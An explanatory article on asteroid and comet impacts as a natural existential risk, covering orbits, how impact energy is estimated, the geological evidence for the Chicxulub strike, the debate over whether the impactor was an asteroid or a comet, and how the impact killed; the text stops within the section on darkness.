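# Asteroid and comet impact as a natural existential risk: warning times, the Chicxulub evidence and the odds

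## What can strike Earth, and what sets the force of a strike?

An impact event is a collision between Earth and a body from space, nearly always an asteroid or a comet. Asteroids are pieces of rock or metal left over from the formation of the planets. Comets formed farther from the Sun and contain a lot of ice, which turns to gas near the Sun and gives them their hazy heads and tails. Small pieces of both burn up in the atmosphere every day, but large ones arrive very rarely. About 66 million years ago, one roughly 10 km wide struck what is now Mexico and set off the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Another body of that size could hit Earth, and because human action would not be the cause, researchers who study threats to humanity's survival class impacts as a natural existential risk.

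How early astronomers could foresee a strike depends on the object's orbit. An asteroid that passes near Earth usually circles the Sun in a few years, so astronomers can find it on one pass, check it on the next and compute its path for decades or centuries ahead. A comet on a very long orbit may take thousands or millions of years to return, and it spends nearly all of that time too far away for any telescope to detect. According to Hemmelgarn, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets*, most such comets are not discovered until they are already heading toward the inner Solar System, which leaves at most about two years between discovery and a possible impact.

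### Orbits and where the bodies come from

Astronomers measure distances in the solar system in astronomical units (au), where one au is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. They describe an orbit with six numbers, the orbital elements. The semi-major axis is half the length of the ellipse. Its value in au, raised to the power 1.5, gives the orbital period in years, so a body with a semi-major axis of 2.5 au takes about four years to circle the Sun. Eccentricity measures how stretched the ellipse is, from 0 for a circle to just under 1 for a very thin ellipse. Inclination is the orbit's tilt against the plane of Earth's orbit. Two more angles give the directions in which the ellipse tilts and points, and the sixth number gives the body's position along the orbit on a given date. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun is called the perihelion.

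A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 astronomical units (au) of the Sun. The name describes the orbit, so an NEO may be on the far side of the Sun today, according to *Near-Earth Objects*, a page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The Catalina Sky Survey's *What are NEOs?* gives the known total as about 42,000 as of July 2026. Asteroids make up 99% of NEOs, according to the *Glossary* of NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS).

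Many of these objects never cross Earth's path. CNEOS's *NEO Groups* sorts near-Earth asteroids into Atiras, which stay inside Earth's orbit, Amors, which stay outside it, and Atens and Apollos, which cross Earth's distance from the Sun. Even a crossing orbit can pass well above or below Earth's because it is tilted. Astronomers therefore use the minimum orbit intersection distance (MOID), the smallest gap between two orbits, regardless of where the bodies are along them. CNEOS calls an asteroid potentially hazardous if its MOID with Earth is 0.05 au or less (about 7.5 million km) and its brightness suggests a width of roughly 140 m or more. Even if the MOID is zero, the two bodies collide only if they reach the point where their orbits meet at the same moment.

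Near-Earth asteroids come from the main belt, the ring of asteroids between Mars and Jupiter. Sunlight warms an asteroid, the asteroid radiates the heat away as it turns, and the recoil slowly widens or shrinks its orbit. This is called the Yarkovsky effect, and it is tiny. *NEOMOD* (2023), a computer model of the near-Earth object population, gives a maximum drift of about 0.0002 au in a million years for a body 1 km wide. But the drift can carry an asteroid into a resonance, a zone where its motion is synchronized with a planet's. In the 3:1 resonance, the asteroid orbits the Sun three times for each orbit of Jupiter, so Jupiter's pull repeats in the same pattern and stretches the asteroid's orbit until it reaches Earth's.

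Small asteroids drift faster, and about 80% of those a few tens of metres wide arrive through two strong resonances, the 3:1 and one at the belt's inner edge. For bodies several kilometres wide, the share in *NEOMOD* is only about 30%. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) simulated a billion years of motion for 42,721 known main-belt asteroids more than 5 km wide, using three copies of each with different drifts. At the present rate, one such asteroid leaves the belt about every 93,000 years. It then spends an average of 1.2 million years in near-Earth space before it hits a planet, breaks up near the Sun or leaves the solar system. Most of the large near-Earth asteroids in the model had semi-major axes between 2 and 3 au, so they return every three to five years.

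Short-period comets take less than 200 years to go round the Sun. Kaib and Volk (2022), in *Dynamical Population of Comet Reservoirs*, trace most of them to the scattered disk, a population of icy bodies on stretched orbits beyond Neptune. Neptune's gravity sends some of these bodies inward, where they move among the giant planets, typically for 1 to 10 million years. About a third become short-period comets. Most of the short-period comets we see belong to the Jupiter family, with orbits tilted by less than about 30 degrees and periods of roughly a dozen years or less. Halley-type comets, named after Halley's Comet, which returns about every 76 years, have steeper and sometimes backward orbits, and their origin is still in dispute. Repeated heating wears out all of these comets, perhaps after about fifty passes near the Sun or perhaps after a few hundred. Jupiter-family comets return often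 enough for astronomers to track and predict their paths much as they do for asteroids, although jets of escaping gas push the comets slightly off course.

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. They come from the Oort cloud, a roughly spherical swarm of icy bodies that extends to about 100,000 au. Jan Oort proposed the cloud in 1950 because he noticed an excess of comets with semi-major axes above 10,000 au, and so periods of a million years or more. The Sun's gravity is so weak at such distances that the pull of passing stars and of the Milky Way can move a comet's perihelion in among the planets. If the perihelion of such a comet is at Earth's distance from the Sun, its orbit has an eccentricity of about 0.9999, which means it travels almost straight toward the Sun and back out.

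These outside disturbances also randomize the tilts of the comets' orbits, so long-period comets come from all over the sky, and about half circle the Sun in the opposite direction to Earth. Many are on their first visit to the inner solar system, and astronomers have no record of an earlier pass from which to predict their arrival. Jupiter may then throw a comet out of the solar system or pull it into a shorter orbit. CNEOS counts only comets with periods under 200 years as near-Earth comets, so the usual tallies leave out long-period comets.

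### Why size is uncertain

Most of these bodies appear in a telescope as points of light, and astronomers have to infer their size from how bright they look. They begin by correcting for distance. Absolute magnitude (H) is the brightness a body would have at 1 au from both the Sun and the observer, with its sunlit side in full view. The scale runs backward: lower means brighter. Then comes the harder part, the albedo, which is the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects. A small pale asteroid and a large dark one can have exactly the same H. The conversion that CNEOS uses amounts to

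d = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

where d is the diameter in km and p the albedo. Take a body with H = 17.5. If its albedo is 0.15, it is about 1.1 km wide. If its albedo is 0.05, it is 1.9 km wide.

That is a factor of 1.7 in diameter. Mass scales with the cube of diameter, so the same mistake makes the mass and the impact energy wrong by a factor of five. H is also typically uncertain by half a magnitude, which makes the mass uncertain by another factor of two.

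A good average albedo helps with counting a population but not much with a single object. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, fitted the albedos of 428 NEOs from WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope. They found two overlapping groups, with peaks near 0.03 and 0.17, and roughly a quarter of the objects were in the dark group. Infrared is useful here because a dark surface absorbs more sunlight and gives off more heat, so an infrared telescope does not miss dark bodies the way a visible-light telescope does.

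Comets are harder to size from their brightness than asteroids. Hemmelgarn and colleagues give them albedos of only 0.04 to 0.06, and a bright cloud of gas and dust surrounds the solid core, or nucleus, of an active comet. The comet's total brightness may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the nucleus, which would do the damage in an impact.

### The energy of a strike

The energy a body brings is its kinetic energy,

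E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed at impact. For a sphere of diameter d and density ρ, the mass is (π/6)ρd³. Double the density and the energy doubles; double the speed and it goes up four times; double the diameter and it goes up eight times.

Nothing can hit Earth from space at much less than 11 km/s, because Earth's gravity accelerates whatever falls in. Most asteroids circle the Sun in the same direction as Earth, which keeps their closing speed moderate. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi found a mean impact speed of 20.3 km/s for asteroids over 5 km wide. Comets' impact speeds vary more. Anslow, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth*, note that short-period comets hit at much lower speeds than long-period ones. A long-period comet falls from so far away that it is moving at about 42 km/s when it reaches Earth's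 distance from the Sun. Earth moves at 30 km/s, so a head-on collision would happen at about 72 km/s. Hemmelgarn and colleagues give the same figure as the upper limit and about 50 km/s as typical.

Comets, however, are far less dense than asteroids. The simulations of the Mexican impact in *A steeply-inclined trajectory for the Chicxulub impact* (Collins, Patel and colleagues, 2020) used an asteroid density of 2,630 kg per cubic metre. The European spacecraft Rosetta, which orbited comet 67P, allowed the first precise measurement of a comet's density. *The thermal, mechanical, structural, and dielectric properties of cometary nuclei after Rosetta* (2019), a review, gives it as 532 kg per cubic metre, about half that of water, with 70 to 75% of the comet's volume empty. The review uses an average of about 600 kg per cubic metre for Jupiter-family comets. Its table of estimates contains no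 long-period comet, so using 600 for one is an assumption, though a common one.

A spherical asteroid 10 km wide has a volume of 5.24 × 10¹¹ cubic metres. At 2,600 kg per cubic metre, its mass is 1.36 × 10¹⁵ kg, and at 20 km/s its energy is 2.7 × 10²³ joules. A comet of the same width at 600 kg per cubic metre has less than a quarter of the mass, 3.1 × 10¹⁴ kg, but at 50 km/s its energy is 3.9 × 10²³ joules, over 40% more. One megaton of TNT, the unit used for large nuclear weapons, is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. The table gives both energies in megatons and adds some smaller bodies with the same densities and speeds.

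| Body | Mass (kg) | Energy (joules) | Energy (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, 10 km | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 65 million |
| Comet, 10 km | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 94 million |
| Asteroid, 1 km | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 65,000 |
| Comet, 1 km | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 94,000 |
| Comet, 2 km | 2.5 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 750,000 |

The last two rows are there because of an error in the literature. Hemmelgarn and colleagues give roughly 750,000 megatons for a comet 1 km wide, with the same density and speed as here. That is eight times too high and matches a comet 2 km wide, so they may have used 1 km as the radius. Their wider point, that a comet of modest size can do great harm because it is so fast, still holds.

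The damage from a strike depends on the object's energy, its angle of approach, what it is made of and where it lands. Collins and colleagues simulated impacts at different angles. At 12 km/s, an asteroid 17 km wide made a crater about the size of Chicxulub when it came in at 60 degrees to the ground. At 30 degrees, it took an asteroid 21 km wide, with nearly twice the mass, to make a crater that size. A crater's size is therefore not enough to work out the size of the object that made it. A large, slow object and a smaller, faster one can also leave similar craters.

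### From regional disaster to existential catastrophe

A regional disaster destroys a city or a larger area through blast, heat and sometimes tsunamis, but the rest of the world keeps functioning. Mehta and Stahl (2022), in *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, put impacts by bodies 50 to 150 m wide in this class.

A global catastrophe does serious harm everywhere, even on the far side of the planet from the impact. The main worry is that dust and other material high in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. *Investigations into the impact of astronomical phenomena on the terrestrial biosphere* (2015) adopts a common definition, the death of a quarter of the world's population. It puts the threshold at about 200,000 megatons and equates that with a stony body 2 km wide travelling at 20 km/s, though at the density used above, 1.5 km would be enough. Both numbers are rough,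 and Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that there is little data for checking models of global effects. A kilometre-scale strike, by a body 1 to 10 km wide, broadly belongs in this class.

If a quarter of the world's roughly 8 billion people died, about 2 billion would be dead and 6 billion would survive. That would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but it would be far from human extinction, in which nobody survives. The term "extinction-scale strike", used for a body about 10 km wide or more, can mislead because it refers to the size of the object that struck 66 million years ago and to what happened to other species then. It does not establish whether humans would die out after such a strike.

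An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity's long-term potential never recovers. If anyone survived a strike, it would therefore be existential only if humanity never recovered, however many people had died. An estimate of the existential risk must combine an estimate of how often large bodies hit Earth with a judgement about how survivors would fare, for which there are no astronomical data.

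## How do we know that an asteroid struck 66 million years ago?

The first physical evidence came from a bed of clay about 1 cm thick near Gubbio, in central Italy. The clay lies between beds of limestone that formed on a deep sea floor. The limestone below contains shells of plankton species typical of the late Cretaceous, which disappear abruptly at the clay. The limestone above starts with a new species too small to see even with a hand lens. Geologists recognize this level around the world as the K-Pg boundary, the rock layer that marks the end of the Cretaceous period.

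In the late 1970s the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel hoped to use iridium to measure how long the clay had taken to settle. Iridium, a platinum-group metal, dissolves readily in molten iron, so when iron sank to form Earth's core it took most of the iridium with it. Chondrites, the most common stony meteorites, come from asteroids that never melted, so their iridium is still spread through the rock. The concentration of iridium in Earth's crust is only one ten-thousandth of that in meteorites, according to Luis Alvarez's *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts*. A little meteorite dust falls on the sea floor all the time, so a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium.

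In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) began by measuring 28 elements in 12 samples from around Gubbio. Twenty-seven rose and fell in much the same pattern, but iridium jumped about thirtyfold at the boundary. In further samples, iridium held steady at about 0.3 parts per billion in the Cretaceous rock, rose to 9.1 in the boundary clay, and returned to the background level within a metre above it. (These figures are for what remained after acid had dissolved the limestone.) The increase was about 160-fold at Stevns Klint, a sea cliff in Denmark, and about twentyfold in New Zealand.

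The group tested several other explanations for the iridium and found evidence against each. Two older clay seams less than 2 m below the boundary had no detectable iridium, suggesting that clay does not simply collect it from its surroundings. The spike also appeared in Danish and New Zealand samples, so it was not peculiar to Italy. Seawater appeared to contain too little iridium. Pacific water off California had less than 4 × 10⁻¹³ grams per gram, so a column 100 m deep, the maximum they assumed for the ancient Danish sea, could supply at most 4 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. The Danish clay had about 72 billionths. A nearby exploding star could have showered Earth with iridium, but it should also have left plutonium-244, which decays slowly enough for some to survive, and they found none. They concluded that a large asteroid had hit Earth.

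### Working out the size from the iridium

If the iridium came from one body, the amount in the clay gives the body's mass. The 1980 paper uses the formula

M = sA / (0.22 f)

where M is the mass of the asteroid, s the iridium in each square centimetre of the layer, A the surface area of Earth and f the fraction of iridium in a primitive meteorite. The number 0.22 is the share of the material that spreads worldwide. It comes from the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, when about 4 of the 18 cubic kilometres of rock that the volcano threw out reached the stratosphere.

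At the Danish value of 72 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre, a layer covering Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres would hold 3.7 × 10¹¹ grams, or 370,000 tonnes. Iridium makes up about half a millionth of a primitive meteorite, so it takes 7.3 × 10¹⁷ grams of meteorite to supply that much. Dividing by 0.22 raises the mass to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ grams. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is about 14 km wide. The Italian clay has only roughly 8 to 10 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre, and the same steps give about 7 km. Alvarez and colleagues made four independent estimates of the diameter in all, which fell within 10 ± 4 km.

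The two sites differ by a factor of seven to nine, but diameter depends on the cube root of mass, so the estimated diameters differ only by a factor of two. Geologists now have many more sites to average. Desch, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The breakup of a long-period comet is not a likely match*, give a worldwide total of 2.0 to 2.8 × 10¹¹ grams, which the 1980 formula converts to a diameter of 12 or 13 km. The Krakatoa figure is the least reliable part of this estimate, since a volcano is a poor model for an impact. If all of the asteroid's material had spread around the world, the diameter would be 40% smaller, or 7 to 8 km.

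### Debris from the impact

Iridium shows that extraterrestrial material arrived, but not that it arrived violently. The evidence for a violent impact is shocked quartz, whose grains are crossed by sets of thin parallel planes where a pressure wave has permanently deformed the crystal. Volcanoes do not produce this damage. Geologists otherwise find it only at impact sites and nuclear test sites, but it occurs in the boundary clay all over the world. The only good explanation is that an impact shocked the rock and threw pieces of it across the planet.

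The clay also contains spherules, beads mostly a millimetre or less across. Some are droplets of melted rock that cooled into glass in flight, and others condensed from vaporized rock. Within a few thousand kilometres of the impact site, the glass spherules form their own layer below the iridium-rich one. Beyond about 6,000 km, only the iridium-rich layer is present, usually a few millimetres thick. Researchers have found its iridium peak at well over 100 places on land and under the sea, according to *Fingerprinting the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary impact with Zn isotopes*.

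The debris gets thicker, and the shocked grains larger and more numerous, toward the Gulf of Mexico. *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* describes widespread deposits from tsunamis and debris flows around the impact site. A bed of this age on the Brazos River in Texas, then under a shallow sea, is a well-established tsunami deposit, according to *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*. Much farther north, at Tanis in North Dakota, a surge of water left a thick bed of mud. *A seismically induced onshore surge deposit at the KPg boundary, North Dakota* attributes the surge to shaking from the impact. The mud contains spherules, shocked minerals and unaltered impact glass, some of it inside amber, and the clay on top has an iridium peak of 3.8 parts per billion. None of this material occurs in the rock just above or below.

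### The crater

In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified the probable crater. It is centred near the village of Chicxulub, on the north coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and is buried under several hundred metres of younger sediment. About half of it is under the sea. Two of the co-authors, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, had noticed circular patterns in the area's gravity and magnetism while surveying it for Mexico's state oil company. They had suggested in 1981 that an impact caused the patterns, but with little effect. Old drill cores from the site turned out to contain shocked quartz and rock that had melted.

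Dating linked the crater to the boundary. When rock melts, it loses its argon gas, and new argon builds up as potassium decays, so the ratio of argon to potassium gives the time since the rock was molten. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues got 65.0 million years for both the crater's melt rock and glass spherules from the boundary layer. Geologists later revised the age to 66 million years, as Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025) notes. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues found that the impact and the extinction happened within about 32,000 years of each other, the limit of their method's precision.

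Early estimates of the crater's width ranged from 170 to 300 km, a difference of roughly a factor of ten in impact energy. Seismic surveys in 1996 and 2005 narrowed the range to 180 to 200 km. They also clearly imaged the peak ring, a buried circle of hills about 80 km across inside the crater. In computer models, such rings form when the shattered ground briefly flows like a liquid, rising in the middle and then collapsing outward. An international expedition drilled into the ring in 2016 to test this. The drill passed through roughly 100 m of impact debris and reached fractured, heavily shocked granite that had been more than 3 km down before the impact, as the models predicted.

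Four laboratories independently found a spike in iridium in the same core, in sediment on top of the crater's peak ring and just below the first limestone of the next geological period (Goderis, Sato and colleagues, 2021, *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure*). The water in the crater had calmed within years to decades, which let the fine dust settle there as it did elsewhere. The iridium's position is strong evidence against the argument by a minority of geologists, most prominently Gerta Keller, that the impact came about 300,000 years before the extinction. If they were right, a long stretch of ordinary sediment should separate the crater's debris from the iridium.

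To estimate the energy, geologists reconstruct the transient crater, the deep bowl that existed briefly before its sides collapsed. It was 80 to 100 km wide, which implies about 5 × 10²³ joules, or 120 million megatons of TNT. Other estimates are closer to 10²³ joules. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, the crater's lopsided shape best matched an impact from the northeast at 45 to 60 degrees to the ground. An asteroid striking at those angles and about 18 km/s would have to be 12 to 14 km wide to make a crater that size. The iridium gives a similar width by an almost entirely separate method.

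### Asteroid or comet?

The crater and the shocked quartz don't show whether the body was an asteroid or a comet, a difference that affects how much warning we would have of such a strike. Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Breakup of a Long-Period Comet as the Origin of the Dinosaur Extinction*, proposed that a large comet broke up as it passed the Sun and that one of its pieces hit Earth a month or two later.

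Siraj and Loeb started from the problem that suitable objects rarely hit Earth. By their figures, asteroids at least 10 km wide hit about once every 350 million years. The Chicxulub object had the composition of a carbonaceous chondrite, a dark, carbon-bearing kind of meteorite, and they assume that only a tenth of asteroids share it. Asteroids of the right size and composition would therefore hit about once every 3.5 billion years. Intact long-period comets of the right size would hit once every 3.8 to 11 billion years.

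If large comets broke up, there would be more suitable bodies. In a simulation of 100,000 comets, about a fifth of those that crossed Earth's orbit had just passed within the Sun's Roche limit, the distance at which the Sun's tidal pull can tear apart a body held together only by its own gravity. Suppose a comet 60 km wide breaks into about 630 pieces, each 7 km wide. Comets that large are about 8.6 times rarer than comets 7 km wide, but each supplies 630 possible impactors. If a fifth of them break up, the rate rises by a factor of 0.2 × 630 / 8.6, or about 15, to one strike every 250 to 730 million years. Siraj and Loeb also assume that nearly all comets are carbonaceous, based on dust that NASA's Stardust mission brought back from Comet Wild 2.

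The estimate of 630 pieces is the weakest part of the argument. As a comet breaks up, its debris spreads out while gravity gathers it back into clumps, and the balance between the two sets the number of pieces. Desch and colleagues calculated that a typical pass would produce about 12 pieces, and that a comet skimming the Sun's surface would produce at most 50. Twelve pieces would only double the rate of comet strikes. Known breakups have also produced far fewer than 630 pieces. Jupiter tore Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 into about 20, and similar breakups left chains of 6 to 25 craters on two of Jupiter's moons. Desch and colleagues add that 630 pieces would reach Earth's orbit as a string only about 50 Earth diameters long, so if one piece hit, about a dozen others should have hit too. There is no sign of their craters.

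*The Chicxulub Impactor* (2021), an earlier paper by the same critics, argued for 20 pieces and, with that number, put the chance of a comet at no more than about 21%. In their *Reply to Desch et al. (2021)*, Siraj and Loeb defend 630 as an upper limit, but also argue that even with only 20 pieces, a comet would be up to twice as likely as an asteroid.

Whether a comet or an asteroid is the more likely impactor therefore depends heavily on the share of large asteroids that are carbonaceous. With 20 pieces, Siraj and Loeb's formula gives one comet strike every 1.5 billion years at best. If a tenth of large asteroids are carbonaceous, one of those strikes every 3.5 billion years, so a comet is more likely. But Desch and colleagues put the share at 40 to 50%, which means one strike every 700 to 900 million years and makes an asteroid about twice as likely as a comet. Siraj and Loeb object that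 the higher figure counts dark asteroids, and that a dark surface does not prove a carbonaceous composition. They also point out that only about 5% of the meteorites that fall in Antarctica are carbonaceous. Meteorites are a doubtful guide, though, because carbonaceous rock crumbles easily and small pieces often break up in the air, while a body 10 km wide reaches the ground whatever its strength. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi's work on large impactors also supports a high share of dark asteroids. If composition is ignored, asteroids this large strike once every 350 million years, so the chance of at least one strike in the past 250 million years is just over 50%.

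The iridium is also evidence against a comet. A comet would have brought less iridium than an asteroid, because ice makes up part of its mass and because its higher speed means that less mass delivers the same energy. Desch and colleagues estimate that a comet would have brought about 0.1 × 10¹¹ grams, only around 4% of what a suitable asteroid would deliver. In their reply, Siraj and Loeb cite 2013 conference papers that used only the most reliable sites and inferred a body of about 10¹⁷ grams, the mass of the comet fragment they propose. A body of that mass would hold only 0.5 × 10¹¹ grams of iridium even if it were entirely meteorite rock. The two sides therefore disagree by a factor of at least four about how much iridium is in the layer. The difference between the Danish and Italian clays shows how such a disagreement can arise.

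### What the chemistry excludes

Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, studied ruthenium, another platinum-group metal. Its isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses, occur in slightly different proportions on Earth and in each family of meteorites, with differences on the order of one part in 10,000. But Earth's crust has so little ruthenium that even 0.5% of meteorite material in a sample gives it the meteorite's proportions.

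Ruthenium in boundary clay from Denmark, Italy and Spain has the same mix of isotopes, which matches the average for carbonaceous chondrites. That excludes ordinary chondrites, the most common meteorites, which come from asteroids that formed closer to the Sun. It also rules out the volcanoes of India's Deccan Traps as the source of the clay's platinum-group metals, because their lava has the same ruthenium isotopes as the rest of Earth. Ruthenium from five other impacts in the past 470 million years is more like that of ordinary chondrites.

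Carbonaceous asteroids probably formed beyond Jupiter, and the giant planets later scattered some of them into the main belt. Comets also formed in the outer solar system, so an origin there does not settle whether the impactor was an asteroid or a comet. The two-letter groups into which researchers divide carbonaceous chondrites are more useful, because many researchers think one group, CI, is the closest match to comets. Desch and colleagues reviewed three older lines of evidence, including a small piece of meteorite that Frank Kyte found in boundary sediment from the Pacific. The table adds the ruthenium result.

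| Evidence | Groups that fit | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorite fragment from the Pacific | CV, CO, CR, possibly CM | CI |
| Chromium isotopes | CM, CR, CH, CB | CI, CV, CO |
| Proportions of platinum-group metals | CM, CO, CR | CI, Deccan lava |
| Ruthenium isotopes | The carbonaceous average | CI, ordinary chondrites, Deccan lava |

Only CM and CR fit all of the first three rows. In January 2025, *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* gave a similar list: CO, CM or CR. The geochemist Richard Walker, who was not involved in the ruthenium study, told Scientific American that its interpretation was not new but that it made the case for a carbonaceous asteroid "much more ironclad" (*We Know the Origins of the Asteroid That Killed the Dinosaurs*).

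All four rows exclude CI chondrites, but they exclude a comet only if comets are like CI chondrites, a condition that Fischer-Gödde and colleagues state. Siraj and Loeb dispute the resemblance, because some of the Stardust grains resemble CM material as well as CI. The grains are tiny and come from a single comet. Desch told Scientific American that the body "probably wasn't a comet", but that being certain would require detailed isotope measurements on much larger samples of pristine comet material, which nobody had yet obtained.

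## How did the Chicxulub impact kill?

About three-quarters of all species died out at the end of the Cretaceous, including every dinosaur except the birds. Most of these species lived thousands of kilometres from Mexico, far beyond the reach of the blast, so the impact must have killed them in some other way. Geologists mostly agree on what filled the air afterwards (dust, soot, sulfur and hot falling debris) but not on which of these was deadliest. Heat could have killed within hours, darkness and cold over months or years, and changes in the ocean over much longer.

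### The first minutes

Within seconds, the shock of the collision melted or vaporized the asteroid and a great deal of the rock beneath it. A plume of vapor, molten rock and dust rose from the growing crater at several thousand degrees. Its glow may have set vegetation alight as far as 3,000 km away, beyond which the plume was below the horizon. A blast wave in the air then knocked down everything in its path, and near the crater a curtain of broken rock fell just behind it.

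Seismic waves from the impact travelled faster than the blast, at several kilometres a second. They reached Tanis in North Dakota, about 3,000 km away, in roughly ten minutes and set off a surge that buried fish. Some of the paddlefish have spherules in their gills, according to Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth*, so debris was probably already falling while they were still breathing. Eos' *A post impact deep freeze for dinosaurs* notes that their bones show they died in the northern spring.

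The asteroid hit a shallow sea and also raised a tsunami. Range, Arbic and colleagues (2022) ran the first global simulation of it in *The Chicxulub Impact Produced a Powerful Global Tsunami*. They modelled the first ten minutes with a hydrocode, a program that treats both rock and water as flowing materials, and then used an ocean model to follow the wave around the world. A tsunami kills along coasts but does little to plankton in the open ocean or to animals far inland. According to Eos, the effects of the first hours and days were too brief and too local to explain the extinction. That seems right for the blast, the earthquake and the tsunami, but it may be wrong for the heat.

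### The first hours: heat from falling debris

The impact threw some rock out of the atmosphere, and most of it fell back around the planet. A gram of rock that re-enters at 8 km/s carries 32,000 joules, nearly eight times the energy of a gram of TNT, and air resistance turns almost all of that into heat. If enough debris came down at once, it would have made the upper atmosphere hot enough to scorch the ground below.

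Researchers first calculated that the heat could have ignited forests on every continent, assuming that equal amounts of debris arrived everywhere at about the same speed. Later researchers simulated how the impact threw out the rock and found that the heat would have varied with distance and direction from the crater. When they reproduced these pulses of heat in a fire laboratory, the pulses for only some regions could start fires. The usual view became that the falling spherules radiated enough heat to kill thin-skinned animals caught in the open, but not enough to ignite plants.

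In July 2026 Brandon Johnson, a planetary scientist at Purdue University, and three colleagues revived the argument that the impact killed by heat, according to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026). They started from a layer of extremely fine dust that other researchers had described at Tanis in 2023. *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms* reports that a similar layer has since been found in the Raton Basin, on the border of Colorado and New Mexico. Johnson suspects that the dust came from rock vapor that never condensed into spherules. The spherules in his team's calculation are about 0.25 mm wide. The dust grains are a hundredth of that width, 2.5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), so small that they would have stayed aloft as the spherules fell.

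The dust would have trapped heat from the spherules, much of which would normally have escaped into space. In the team's calculation, the dust let through a fraction of only 10⁻²⁸⁶, effectively none. Alexandria Johnson, the co-author who studies clouds, told Physics World's *‘Lid’ of asteroid dust smothered and burned the dinosaurs, say scientists* that she had asked for the numbers to be checked. With almost all the heat going down, the calculated surface heating was 3.5 times stronger than from spherules alone. Purdue University puts the total at 17 times the dose of thermal radiation that is certain to kill a person, enough to ignite grass, pine needles and lichen, and perhaps wood.

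These two figures suggest that the dust matters more for the fires than for animals in the open. If the dose rises in step with the heating, the spherules alone would have given an unsheltered person several times the lethal dose, since 17 divided by 3.5 is about five. Craig O'Neill, a geophysicist who was not involved, estimates in Smithsonian Magazine's *The dino killing asteroid strike may have transformed our planet* that the heat lasted about 30 minutes, while Johnson speaks of deaths within the first hour or two.

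The result depends on the dust having spread worldwide while the spherules were still falling, which not all simulations support. In one, the rising plume holds only 10 to 20% of the ejected mass, too little vapor to account for the spherules found far from the crater. The rest leaves in a curtain of debris around the plume, which collapses onto the top of the atmosphere and spreads sideways as a fast cloud that circles the Earth in four or five hours. Debris in that cloud may settle thousands of kilometres from where it first hit the air, so the thickness of the layer at a site would be a poor guide to the heat released above it. Johnson replies that the impact vaporized more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, enough to spread around the planet. He hopes to test this with three-dimensional simulations. Until someone does, the factor of 3.5 is best read as what would follow if the dust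 had spread worldwide.

### Did the whole world burn?

If the heat was strong enough to light forests everywhere, there should be traces of fire everywhere. Boundary clay around the world does contain soot at the same level as the iridium, so both must have settled at about the same time. But soot can travel far from a fire, and some of it could have come from oil and other organic matter in the rock that the asteroid hit.

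Hu, Tabor and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for the origins of soot emissions from the Refining Soot Emissions*, tried to determine whether the soot came from the impact site or from local fires. Soot from the impact site should thin out with distance, while soot from local fires should be patchy and follow the amount of vegetation in each region. They simulated both cases, tracking soot and the heavier charcoal particles separately, and found that only widespread fires could match the amounts in the clay.

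That is good evidence that fires burned over large areas, but not that the whole world caught fire in the first hour. Lightning could have ignited plants weeks or months later, after they had died in the dark and dried out. In a layer a few millimetres thick, soot that settled over several months would look much the same as soot from immediate fires. *Timing and causes of forest fire at the K–Pg boundary* describes considerable debate over the nature, timing and cause of the fires. The best direct evidence of burning comes from North America, fairly close to the crater. Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, a palaeontologist at University College London who was not involved in Johnson's study, told AGU that a record of completely global wildfires may yet turn up, but "We just don't have it so far." Charcoal from boundary rocks in the southern hemisphere would help most, because the heat pulse and the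 older picture of patchier fires lead to different predictions there.

### Months to years: darkness

Plants and plankton need light, and nearly everything else eats them or eats something that does. Three materials could have blocked the Sun: dust (pulverized or condensed rock), soot (carbon from fires or from the target rock), and sulfate aerosols (tiny droplets that form from sulfur gases). Soot absorbs sunlight very strongly, while sulfate mostly scatters it, which cools the surface without making it completely dark.

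The effect of the dust depends heavily on grain size. If the grains are half as wide, the same mass of dust has twice the area to block light, and each grain falls about a quarter as fast. Researchers for a time dismissed rock dust as a main cause of the darkness, partly because they assumed coarser grains and much less dust in total.

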